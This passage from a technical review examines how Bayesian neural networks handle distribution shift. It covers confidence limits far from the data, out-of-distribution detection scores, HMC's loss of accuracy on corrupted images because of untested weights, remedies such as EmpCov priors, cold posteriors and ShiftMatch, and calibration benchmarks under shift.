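| Distance $\delta$ | Single network, $b = 0$ | $b = 0.1$ | $b = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.867 |
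| 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.99998 | 0.914 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.9999997 | 0.916 |

Without a distribution over the weights, the confidence goes to 1. A distribution over the weights makes the limit depend on $b$, the variance of the logit's slope among the sampled networks. The confidence levels off at about 0.92 when $b = 4$, but the limit is practically 1 when $b = 0.1$. Reordering or rescaling neurons does not add to this variance.

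Far enough away, nearly every sampled network gives one class a probability close to 1, so the averaged probability approaches the share of networks that predict class 1. For a Gaussian slope with mean 3 and variance 4, this share is 0.933, and the approximation gives 0.916. Almost all the remaining predictive entropy comes from disagreement between networks, since each network's own prediction has almost no entropy.

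A ceiling on confidence is useful, but it doesn't by itself identify unfamiliar inputs. Even with $b = 4$, confidence in the table rises with distance toward a limit of 0.92, which is lower than the confidence for an easy training image but higher than for an ambiguous one. Confidence would return to 0.5 only if the variance grew faster than $\delta^2$. Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) proposed adding infinitely many features to a ReLU network to achieve this.

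The limit also describes inputs at unlimited distance from the origin, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. A picture of a house number may be no further from the origin than a picture of a cat, so how well predictive uncertainty detects such unfamiliar images has to be measured.

### Detection scores

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Izmailov and colleagues tested HMC, a deep ensemble, and two methods designed to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method. The OOD images were photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) and pictures of house numbers (SVHN). ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before computing the confidence. The Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian to the network's internal features for each class and scores an input by its distance from the nearest class mean, relative to the spread of the features. It does not use the predicted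 probabilities.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

Izmailov and colleagues describe the HMC result on CIFAR-100 as competitive with ODIN. But on house numbers, HMC ranks about 12 in every 100 pairs of images in the wrong order, compared with 1 in 100 for the Mahalanobis method, which needs no distribution over the weights. House numbers look much less like the training images than CIFAR-100 photographs do, so under the disagreement argument they should have been easier to detect.

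The confidence used as the HMC score includes each network's own uncertainty about the label, so it only indirectly tests whether the networks disagree. Toure and Stephens tested disagreement more directly, using mutual information for two classification tasks and the predictive standard deviation for air pollution forecasts. They tested each model on data from a different population, city or kind of text than it was trained on. SWAG, one of the methods they compared, fits a Gaussian to the weights from the later stages of training.

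| Method | Adult patients, then newborns | Beijing, then Guangzhou | Film reviews, then news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank posterior | 0.802 | 0.710 | 0.640 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.770 | 0.492 | 0.622 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.738 | 0.730 | 0.657 |
| SWAG | 0.634 | 0.585 | 0.613 |

The low-rank posterior had the highest AUROC for newborns, but the ensemble had the highest on the other two tasks. The differences for newborns are uncertain, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.05 for mean-field inference and 0.06 for the ensemble. For film reviews and news, no method exceeded 0.66, although a person can easily tell the two kinds of text apart.

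Methods can rank very differently on detecting unfamiliar inputs and on calibration. The ensemble's prediction intervals for Beijing were much too narrow, yet it was the best at detecting data from Guangzhou. Mean-field inference had far better intervals but detected those data no better than chance.

Toure and Stephens report an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for single networks because they measure disagreement, which is always zero for a single network. Their comparison does not show whether disagreement detects these shifts better than a single network's confidence would.

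### Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better inference cannot make a classifier's uncertainty a reliable way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. That uncertainty is about which known label to assign, not whether the input comes from another distribution. A network trained to distinguish trucks from cars need not learn what separates both from dogs. If a dog shares the features that the network associates with trucks, the network may confidently call it a truck.

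A classifier can be uncertain about the label of a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is rightly uncertain. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate these photographs from out-of-distribution images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as certain about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs, so detecting the textures by uncertainty was close to chance.

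They also tested 14 image classifiers at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. On average, the classifiers also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images. Results for text were worse. A language model that predicted whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own dataset, but at the same kind of threshold it accepted more than 92% of examples from two other datasets.

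Measuring disagreement between the sampled networks instead of total uncertainty answers part of this criticism. If every network is equally unsure whether to label a photograph cat or dog, the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, is zero. D'Angelo and Henning use disagreement for this reason. Measuring disagreement doesn't help with the striped textures if all the networks rely on the same features and so make the same confident mistake.

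Li and colleagues have a separate objection to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that with unlimited training data, the posterior collapses and epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input, including unfamiliar ones, so low epistemic uncertainty does not show that an input is familiar. To illustrate this, they took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a new output layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, with a Laplace approximation for its weights. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection worsened, approaching the MAP solution's performance.

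The experiment supports the objection for this kind of model, but the general claim is too strong. An output layer on fixed features is much closer to the regular models of classical theory than a full neural network is. D'Angelo and Henning point out that a model usually accepts many more inputs than the training distribution can produce, and that disagreement on those inputs can remain even with unlimited data. Young's example with a hidden bit has the same property.

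A classifier with two features shows how an unfamiliar input can raise predictive uncertainty. Let the logit be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with $x_2 = 0$ in every training example and a prior of $N(0,1)$ on $w_2$. Even unlimited training data would determine only $w_1$ and leave $w_2$ at its prior. Suppose a new input has $w_1x_1 = 4$. If $x_2 = 0$, the model's confidence is 0.98. If $x_2 = 3$, the uncertainty in $w_2$ gives the logit a variance of 9 and lowers the confidence to about 0.87.

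This reply works only if the unfamiliar input activates a feature that the training data left unconstrained. If the network maps a dog to the same features as a truck, no distribution over the output weights can separate them. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs almost coincided with those for cats. The Mahalanobis method, which had reached an AUROC of 0.991 on house numbers, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, so measuring distance between features is not a general solution either.

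Their criticism also applies to the standard that D'Angelo and Henning set for a good detector, which is uncertainty that follows the training density. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

and the denominator alone does not determine it. Li and colleagues give the example of familiar inputs from $N(0,1)$ and OOD inputs from $N(2,1)$. Ranking inputs by their density under the training distribution treats $-2$ and $2$ as equally suspicious, although OOD inputs are far more common near 2. Its AUROC is 0.86, while ranking by $x$ itself gives 0.92. Even an exact estimate of $p(x)$ is therefore not the best detector when the OOD inputs follow a known pattern.

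A classifier needs training examples of such a pattern to use it. Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "OOD" class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain on a broad set of outside images. In most of their tests with new classes, outlier exposure improved detection, but it also reduced accuracy on valid but altered images by more than 10%. These results are evidence that D'Angelo and Henning's trade-off occurs in ordinary trained networks.

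An uncertainty score may still be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), and AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88 for CIFAR-10 are far above chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that larger models with more pretraining usually do better. But their examples show that when methods do well on one set of OOD inputs, this is weak evidence that they will do well on another.

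### Loss of disagreement in large models

The third premise, that the posterior keeps all the functions that fit the data, may also fail for the approximations used in practice. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected mutual information to fall with more training data and to rise with more weights, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, varying the layer width and training set size.

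On MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks grew wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on little data, where the researchers had expected it to peak. In a related result, the mutual information of an ensemble of ten convolutional networks on test images rose with the size of the training set up to about a thousand images, then fell.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data, the detection AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data. In those settings, the networks disagreed less about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 test images. Detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since larger networks were generally more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same data.

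Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation based on averaging. Suppose that each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble of $M$ networks. As $M$ grows, the average of each group approaches the same limit, so disagreement between the groups vanishes. The disagreement has not left the system, because

$$\text{total disagreement} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{average disagreement within groups},$$

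where each term is a mutual information. Averaging within the groups hides the second term.

For example, suppose that each network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, with equal chance. With a large number of groups, the measures between groups are:

| Networks per group | Averaged probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
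| 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.46 bits |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.21 bits |
| 64 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |

The averaged prediction does not change, so confidence and predictive entropy stay the same while mutual information falls almost to zero. A detector based on mutual information could therefore miss an input that one based on predictive entropy would still flag.

Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of 1 to 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on house numbers fell and the AUROC declined modestly. Part of the decline may be due to having fewer groups to compare. With 12 networks per group there were only two groups, which makes the estimate of disagreement less reliable.

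Kirsch also suggests, more speculatively, that a single wide network already behaves like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. To test this, he searched a wide network trained on MNIST for ten smaller networks that each fitted the data using different parts of the wide network. Together, they recovered most of the mutual information of a real ensemble of wide networks. This shows that a wide network contains varied subnetworks, but Kirsch acknowledges it does not prove that averaging over them causes the loss of disagreement.

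Detection can improve even when disagreement falls. In Kirsch's experiments with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, mutual information fell on both datasets as the networks widened, and the gap between their averages narrowed, but the AUROC rose slightly. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it can rise while all the scores shrink. However, a fixed threshold chosen on a small network would miss more OOD inputs on a large one.

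The exact posterior of an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps its disagreement, as the variance of 90 at $(0, 10)$ showed, so these results should not be read as showing that width removes it. Kirsch suggests a connection with the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which, he says, training takes every member of an ensemble to the same function. This happens only if the members' random starting functions are the same or negligible. Otherwise, training makes the members agree on the training data but leaves differences elsewhere.

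## Accuracy under shift when predictions are averaged over a broad posterior

A classifier should still label a noisy photograph correctly, not just flag it as unfamiliar. In the 2021 experiments of Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, Bayesian model averaging with HMC was the most accurate method on clean images but the least accurate on corrupted ones. Researchers had expected the averaging to improve accuracy on corrupted images.

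### Results on corrupted images

They used HMC to sample the weights of a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) after training on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation. Three chains produced 720 networks, and each sample took about an hour on a cluster of 512 specialised processors. For comparison, they trained single networks in the ordinary way, which approximates the MAP solution, and an ensemble of 50 such networks. They also tested mean-field inference and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that needs less computation than HMC because it adds noise to ordinary training steps on small batches. The last column of the table averages over 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities.

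| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC was six points more accurate than the single network on clean images, but it had no advantage on corrupted ones and was much less accurate for some corruptions. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that on images with the strongest pixelation, HMC reached 44% accuracy and the MAP solution 69%. This 25-point gap is for one corruption at its highest intensity, so it does not show the typical loss.

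The comparison with single networks is less certain than the one with ensembles. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained the single network with five random seeds and found a lower average accuracy under corruption than the original study plotted. They suspect the original plot used only one seed. But they confirmed that HMC was less accurate than the ensemble at every corruption intensity.

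Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found similar failures in smaller networks. They used a five-layer convolutional network and, for MNIST's handwritten digits, also a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units. On foggy or brightened digits, a convolutional network sampled with HMC under a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When the convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on house numbers, HMC was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP solution. HMC did relatively well on rotated, sheared or moved digits.

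These experiments used 90 samples from a single chain, but a shortage of samples does not explain the failures. For the fully connected network, increasing the samples from 100 to 1,200 raised accuracy on brightened digits only from 22.3% to 23.4%.

### Weights that the training data leave untested

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trace much of the problem to weights that have no effect on the training predictions. Some pixels near the edge of MNIST images are black in every training example. If black has the value 0, the weights attached to these pixels are multiplied by 0 throughout training, so the likelihood contains no information about them. If the prior also makes these weights independent of the others, their posterior equals their prior. With a zero-mean Gaussian prior, these weights are 0 in the MAP solution because the prior density is highest there.

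Suppose that 100 such pixels receive random noise at test time. Call their new values $\epsilon_i$, with standard deviation 0.5, and let $\alpha$ be the prior standard deviation of each first-layer weight. The noise changes the total input of hidden neuron $j$ by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} w_{ij}\,\epsilon_i .$$

Across the sampled networks, this disturbance has a standard deviation of $\alpha\sqrt{\sum_i \epsilon_i^2}$, which is about $\alpha\sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 5\alpha$. The standard deviation is 0.5 for $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used in the MNIST experiments with a Gaussian prior. Under the MAP solution, the disturbance is 0 because all 100 weights are 0.

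The disturbances are positive in some networks and negative in others, but averaging does not cancel them, because ReLU units set negative inputs to 0. For example, a neuron whose total input is 0 on a clean image outputs 0. If noise adds a Gaussian disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 across the sampled networks, the neuron's average output rises to 0.20.

Averaging over the posterior can move the prediction to the wrong side of a boundary. For example, a regression network might have two hidden neurons and a last layer that multiplies their outputs by 1 and $-2$. On a clean image, the neurons' total inputs are 0.2 and 0, so the prediction is 0.2. With the same disturbance in each neuron, the average outputs are 0.32 and 0.20, so the averaged prediction is $-0.08$, while the MAP solution still predicts 0.2.

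Reordering or rescaling neurons leaves the function unchanged at every input, but changing the weights on unused pixels leaves it unchanged only while those pixels stay black. The entries for those weights in the sensitivity formula's $J(x)$ are 0 at every training input but not at a corrupted one.

### Linear dependences in the inputs

Pixels that are always black are a special case. Suppose instead that two pixels always have the same value, $x_1 = x_2$, in the training images. Their contribution to a neuron is

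$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = \tfrac12(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac12(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2).$$

The last term is 0 on all the training images, so the data can determine $w_1 + w_2$ but not $w_1 - w_2$, which keeps its prior distribution. As a result, noise that makes the two pixels unequal affects the neuron. The MAP solution sets $w_1 = w_2$, so a difference between the pixels has no effect.

Proposition 2 of the paper covers any dependence of this type. Assume that the first-layer weights and biases have independent $N(0, \alpha^2)$ priors, and that all the training inputs satisfy

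$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i x_i = c_0$$

for some constants scaled so that $\sum_{i=0}^m c_i^2 = 1$. For each neuron $j$ with bias $b_j$, define

$$w_j^c = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i w_{ij} - c_0 b_j .$$

Then the posterior of $w_j^c$ is its prior, $N(0, \alpha^2)$, while the MAP solution has $w_j^c = 0$. In a ReLU network, violating the equation at test time generally changes the averaged prediction but does not affect the MAP prediction.

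The proof rotates the input coordinates so that the constant combination becomes a single coordinate that is always 0, like the black pixel. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances is unchanged by rotation, so the earlier argument applies.

A convolutional layer needs a separate version of the result because it applies the same small filter across the image, so no weight belongs to a particular pixel. Proposition 3 therefore replaces whole images with the patches that the filter covers. If every patch in the training set satisfies the same linear equation, the corresponding combination of filter weights keeps its prior distribution. A few black pixels at the edge are not enough to meet this condition, because the same weights are also applied to the middle of the image.

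The problem can appear in practice even when the equation holds only approximately. In a linear regression with noise variance 1 and prior variance 0.01, 60,000 examples reduce the weight variance by less than 0.1% in a direction where the inputs have a variance of one millionth.

### Tests of the explanation

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the propositions using principal components, which are perpendicular directions in input space ordered by how much the training data vary along them. They projected the first-layer weights of the MNIST networks onto these directions, using patches for the convolutional network. Along the components where the data varied little, the HMC samples followed the prior almost exactly, and the MAP weights were close to 0.

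Adding noise to the test images along the 50 components with the least variance hardly affected the MAP solution but greatly reduced the accuracy of HMC. When the noise was along the 50 components with the most variance, the two were about equally robust. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the two methods differed under the kind of noise the theory predicts.

The theory also fits the pattern of failures. Random noise adds variance in all directions, so it breaks any linear dependence. Moving a digit leaves the distribution of its 5-by-5 patches unchanged, and convolutional networks sampled with HMC performed well on moved digits.

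A small training set should have the same effect even without a shift, because a few images leave many directions untested. With 50 MNIST training images, the fully connected network was 53.4% accurate under HMC and 66.4% accurate under MAP. With 1,000 images, both accuracies were about 90%.

The evidence is weaker for the ResNet-20 that gave the original result, because the principal-component tests used only the smaller MNIST networks and the propositions describe only the first layer. Later layers can have similar problems. If a hidden neuron outputs 0 on every training image, the training images don't constrain the weights leading out of it, just as they don't constrain the weights from a pixel that is always black in them.

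### Why other methods lose less accuracy

Models that are linear in their weights do not lose accuracy this way. In Bayesian linear regression, the posterior mean of the weights is also the MAP solution, so averaging gives the same mean prediction as the MAP weights. An untested weight with mean 0 adds only variance. Similarly, in the earlier classifier with two features, an untested weight lowered the confidence without changing the predicted class.

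Each member of a deep ensemble is approximately a MAP solution, so its weights in the untested directions are small. Weight decay shrinks them, but Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that ordinary training was still competitive without it, because training starts from small weights. Larger initial weights reduced accuracy on most corruptions. Small weights in these directions therefore protect accuracy under shift, whether they come from weight decay or from initialization.

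SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout have most of this protection because both start from ordinary training. Mean-field inference can match the prior on the weight of an always-black pixel, so it has the same problem there. But for two pixels that are always equal, it cannot leave $w_1 - w_2$ uncertain while keeping $w_1 + w_2$ precise, because that requires a negative correlation and mean-field inference treats the weights as independent. It therefore has to make both weights fairly certain. This independence restriction, which removed justified uncertainty between clusters of data, can protect accuracy here.

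The table gives accuracies for the fully connected network on MNIST.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

Mean-field inference lost far less accuracy than HMC under noise, as expected. It also outperformed MAP on brightened and striped digits, which the theory does not explain.

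A sampler can match HMC's predictions more closely and still be less accurate on corrupted images. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared SGLD with a more elaborate sampler that uses momentum and a cyclical step size. On corrupted images, the elaborate sampler chose the same class as HMC more often (81% of the time against 78%) but was less accurate (76.4% against 78.8%). Good accuracy under corruption is therefore not evidence that a method approximates the posterior well.

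### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A network that loses accuracy could still be useful if its confidence fell by the same amount. Both HMC studies checked for this with the log-likelihood and the expected calibration error. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

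For the ResNet-20, HMC had poor log-likelihood on most corruptions, and at the highest intensity it was slightly worse on average than the single network. The calibration results were mixed. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, HMC had better log-likelihood and calibration error than MAP on average, but it was much worse than the ensemble on both measures under strong corruption. For impulse noise and pixelation at the highest intensity, HMC was also worse than MAP on both measures.

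Confidence therefore fell enough to compensate for some of the lost accuracy, but not reliably. Untested weights lower confidence by making the sampled networks disagree, but they can also push the average towards a wrong class, so there is no reason to expect the lower confidence to compensate reliably.

One could use such a network only to detect unusual inputs and ignore its predictions on them. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues reject this defence. They argue that a model that represents uncertainty well should still classify an image that is clearly recognisable, and they point out that deep ensembles improve on MAP at both detection and accuracy. Their objection is fair for mild corruption, where other methods still classify the images correctly.

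### Changing the prior

If untested weights keep their prior distribution, a prior with less variance in those directions should help. The EmpCov prior does this by using the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ of the training inputs. For the weights leading into a first-layer neuron, it is

$$N(0,\; a\Sigma_x + \varepsilon I),$$

where $a$ sets the scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a principal component with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $a\sigma_i^2 + \varepsilon$. For an always-black pixel it is just $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the disturbance from 100 noisy pixels would have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.5.

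On CIFAR-10 and with the fully connected network on MNIST, EmpCov improved HMC on most corruptions and made it competitive with deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10, it also brought HMC's log-likelihood and calibration error close to those of the ensembles, which no other variant of HMC did consistently. But even with EmpCov, HMC was less accurate than MAP on images with altered contrast.

The convolutional network on MNIST benefited less. Its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, but hardly changed under brightness and fog, which raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. If the 25 weights of a 5-by-5 filter are independent and have standard deviation 0.1, their sum has standard deviation 0.5. A large negative change can then make a ReLU unit output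 zero everywhere in the image.

A second prior, SumFilter, therefore favours filters whose weights sum to nearly 0. With it, the convolutional network was about as accurate as MAP or better on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and an edge-detection filter. It did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise, and in the fully connected network it helped only with brightness and fog. Each prior addresses one kind of failure, so choosing between them requires some idea of which corruption to expect.

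EmpCov also assumes that input directions with little variance are unimportant. Wang and Aitchison note that the older Zellner g-prior instead gives the weights more variance in these directions. They suspect that the g-prior suits problems in which useful inputs have very different scales, while EmpCov suits images.

An input direction with high variance is not necessarily useful for prediction. In one test, ten extra pixels revealed the class of every training image but not of the test images. The EmpCov prior allowed large weights on these pixels, and the fully connected network was 87.0% accurate with it, compared with 90.8% with the Gaussian prior. With the Gaussian prior, HMC was more accurate than MAP (90.8% against 88.7%), so exact averaging does not hurt accuracy under every kind of shift.

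### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior also reduces the variance of untested weights. Where the likelihood is flat, raising a Gaussian prior to the power $1/T$ changes its variance from $\alpha^2$ to $T\alpha^2$. At a temperature of $T = 0.01$, the disturbance in the example falls from $5\alpha$ to $0.5\alpha$.

This agrees with an experiment by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues on noisy MNIST digits. At $T = 1$ and a noise level of 3, a single network sampled by HMC had an accuracy of about 20%, while an ordinarily trained network had nearly 60%. Neither averaging the HMC samples nor changing the scale of the prior closed this gap. At $T = 0.001$, HMC was about as robust as ordinary training.

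Another explanation for the improvement is that HMC samples fit the training data less well than ordinary solutions do, and lowering the temperature brings them closer to the best fit. The two explanations are compatible, because a lower temperature both improves the fit and shrinks the untested weights.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 improved accuracy mostly on noisy images. It reduced accuracy on brightened and striped digits, and the average gain on MNIST was small. On CIFAR-10 it also substantially reduced accuracy on clean images. Cooling narrows the posterior in every direction, so it can remove useful diversity along with the harmful variation.

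### Correcting the test inputs

ShiftMatch, the method that Wang and Aitchison propose, leaves the posterior alone and changes what the network receives. For a single feature $h$, the correction is

$$h' = \frac{h - \text{test mean}}{\text{test standard deviation}} \times \text{training standard deviation} + \text{training mean}.$$

If a pixel was black throughout training, its training mean and standard deviation are both 0, so the correction makes it black again. The full method applies the correction at every layer, and it uses covariance matrices instead of standard deviations so that it also restores the relations between positions in the image. The correction does not change features that already have the training statistics, so Wang and Aitchison could reuse the ResNet-20 samples from the original HMC study.

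The table shows how many percentage points ShiftMatch added to accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Corruption intensity | Single network | Deep ensemble | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 24.6 |

ShiftMatch improved HMC's accuracy about twice as much as the ensemble's at the highest intensity. With ShiftMatch, HMC was more accurate than an uncorrected ensemble but about equal to an ensemble with the same correction. Exact averaging was therefore no longer a disadvantage, though it gave no advantage either. A simpler correction, which matches only the mean and variance of each channel, raised HMC's accuracy by 21.9 points, compared with 24.6 for ShiftMatch.

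Correcting only the input images helped, but much less than correcting every layer. This suggests that dependences among the input pixels are only part of the problem in the ResNet-20. The evidence is not conclusive, because a linear correction of the pixels cannot undo a complicated corruption.

Unlike EmpCov, ShiftMatch needs a batch of similarly corrupted test images to estimate their statistics. It still helped when batches were half clean and half corrupted, but by less. In theory it can reverse a uniform blur exactly if the batch is large enough, but it did poorly on MNIST digits that had been moved. Its accuracy gains did not fully extend to calibration, and the uncorrected ensemble still had the lowest calibration error.

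### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The HMC experiments, from 2021, used small networks and images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, mainly because HMC requires so much computation. Wang and Aitchison tested ShiftMatch on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, but with a single conventionally trained network.

More recent studies of approximate methods report better results under shift. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) uses the same ResNet-20 design with a sampler that works on small batches. It reports that this sampler is more accurate on clean images than the methods it was compared with, and more robust on corrupted images and new collections of similar photographs. The result is useful for practical samplers, but the network is no larger than the one in the earlier work.

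*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) starts from a case much like the unused pixel, in which one input stays fixed throughout training. Its method, VIDS, simulates possible shifts with small resampled datasets and makes predictions less certain far from the training data. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods under covariate shift. Unlike an ordinary weight prior, VIDS includes information about possible shifts.

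*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) tests averaging on sleep scoring, the classification of recordings into stages of sleep. Most approximate Bayesian methods outperformed the corresponding MAP network, and by more on naturally shifted data than on familiar data. Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging separately trained solutions, since adding a Gaussian around each solution did not consistently improve on a plain ensemble. Averaging often reduced overconfidence, but some methods became underconfident.

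The largest models in this group are multimodal language models, which take both images and text. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) compares Bayesian versions of low-rank adapters, which add a small number of trainable weights to a pretrained model. Adding noise to medical images made several Bayesian methods much less certain, while the MAP solution's predictive entropy stayed low. This supports using weight uncertainty to lower confidence on noisy inputs, but higher entropy does not mean that more answers are correct.

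These results are consistent with those from HMC, because under the 2021 explanation, ensembles and many other approximations should avoid the worst losses of accuracy. They do not show whether HMC would fail in the same way on a large model. An adapter leaves most of the pretrained weights fixed, so even an exact posterior over the adapter's weights would not necessarily put random values on the connections from unused pixels.

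## What predictive entropy reveals about errors under shift

Higher entropy on noisy images is useful only if it is associated with more mistakes. The three things to check are whether confidence stays calibrated as the shift grows, whether entropy is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and whether average entropy on unlabelled data predicts accuracy. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

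For example, two invented models each choose between two classes and are right on 60% of the shifted images. Model A's confidence is 0.62 on every image. Model B's confidence is 0.94 when it is right and 0.84 when it is wrong, which averages to 0.90.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Mean predictive entropy | 0.96 bits | 0.45 bits |
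| Mean log loss | 0.97 bits | 1.11 bits |
| AUROC, wrong answers against right ones | 0.5 | 1 |

Both models make 40 errors on 100 images, but Model A's confidence implies 38 errors and Model B's implies only 10. However, Model A's entropy is the same on every image, so it can't help find the errors. Model B's entropy is 0.63 bits on every wrong answer and 0.33 bits on every right one, so rejecting the 40% of images with the highest entropy would remove all its errors.

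If the labels followed the predictive distribution, the average log loss (minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) would equal the predictive entropy. A log loss well above the entropy is therefore a sign of overconfidence. The two are almost equal for Model A, while Model B's loss is more than twice its entropy.

### Calibration as the shift grows

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) is the best-known benchmark for calibration under shift. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities, for a total of 80 shifted versions of each test set. They also trained a network on 37 million examples to predict clicks on online advertisements, then shifted its inputs by replacing categorical values at random.

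The simple baseline was temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a constant $T$ chosen on held-out familiar data. (This is not the temperature of a cold posterior.) Suppose a two-class network gives its chosen class a logit of 4 on every image, for a confidence of 0.98, but is right only 88% of the time. Setting $T = 2$ lowers the confidence to 0.88, which matches the accuracy. If corruption then reduces accuracy to 60% without changing the logits, confidence stays at 0.88, 28 points too high.

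Averaging the predictions of several networks can lower confidence under shift. If ten networks all predict the same class with confidence 0.95, the averaged confidence is also 0.95. If three of them switch to the other class on a corrupted image, each still with confidence 0.95, the averaged confidence falls to 0.68.

For each dataset, the table lists the median expected calibration error over the shifted test sets, followed by the upper quartile, which reflects the harder shifts.

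| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed more than half of the single network's median calibration error, so comparing a Bayesian method only with an unscaled network exaggerates the benefit of averaging. The ensemble's median calibration error was lower than the temperature-scaled network's by about 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. At the upper quartile, the differences were 7 and 8 points. The ensemble therefore helped most under severe shift, but even its calibration got worse as the shift grew.

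The advertising data are an exception. Only dropout improved calibration there. Temperature scaling made it worse, and the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, although its probabilities were more accurate overall at most levels of shift.

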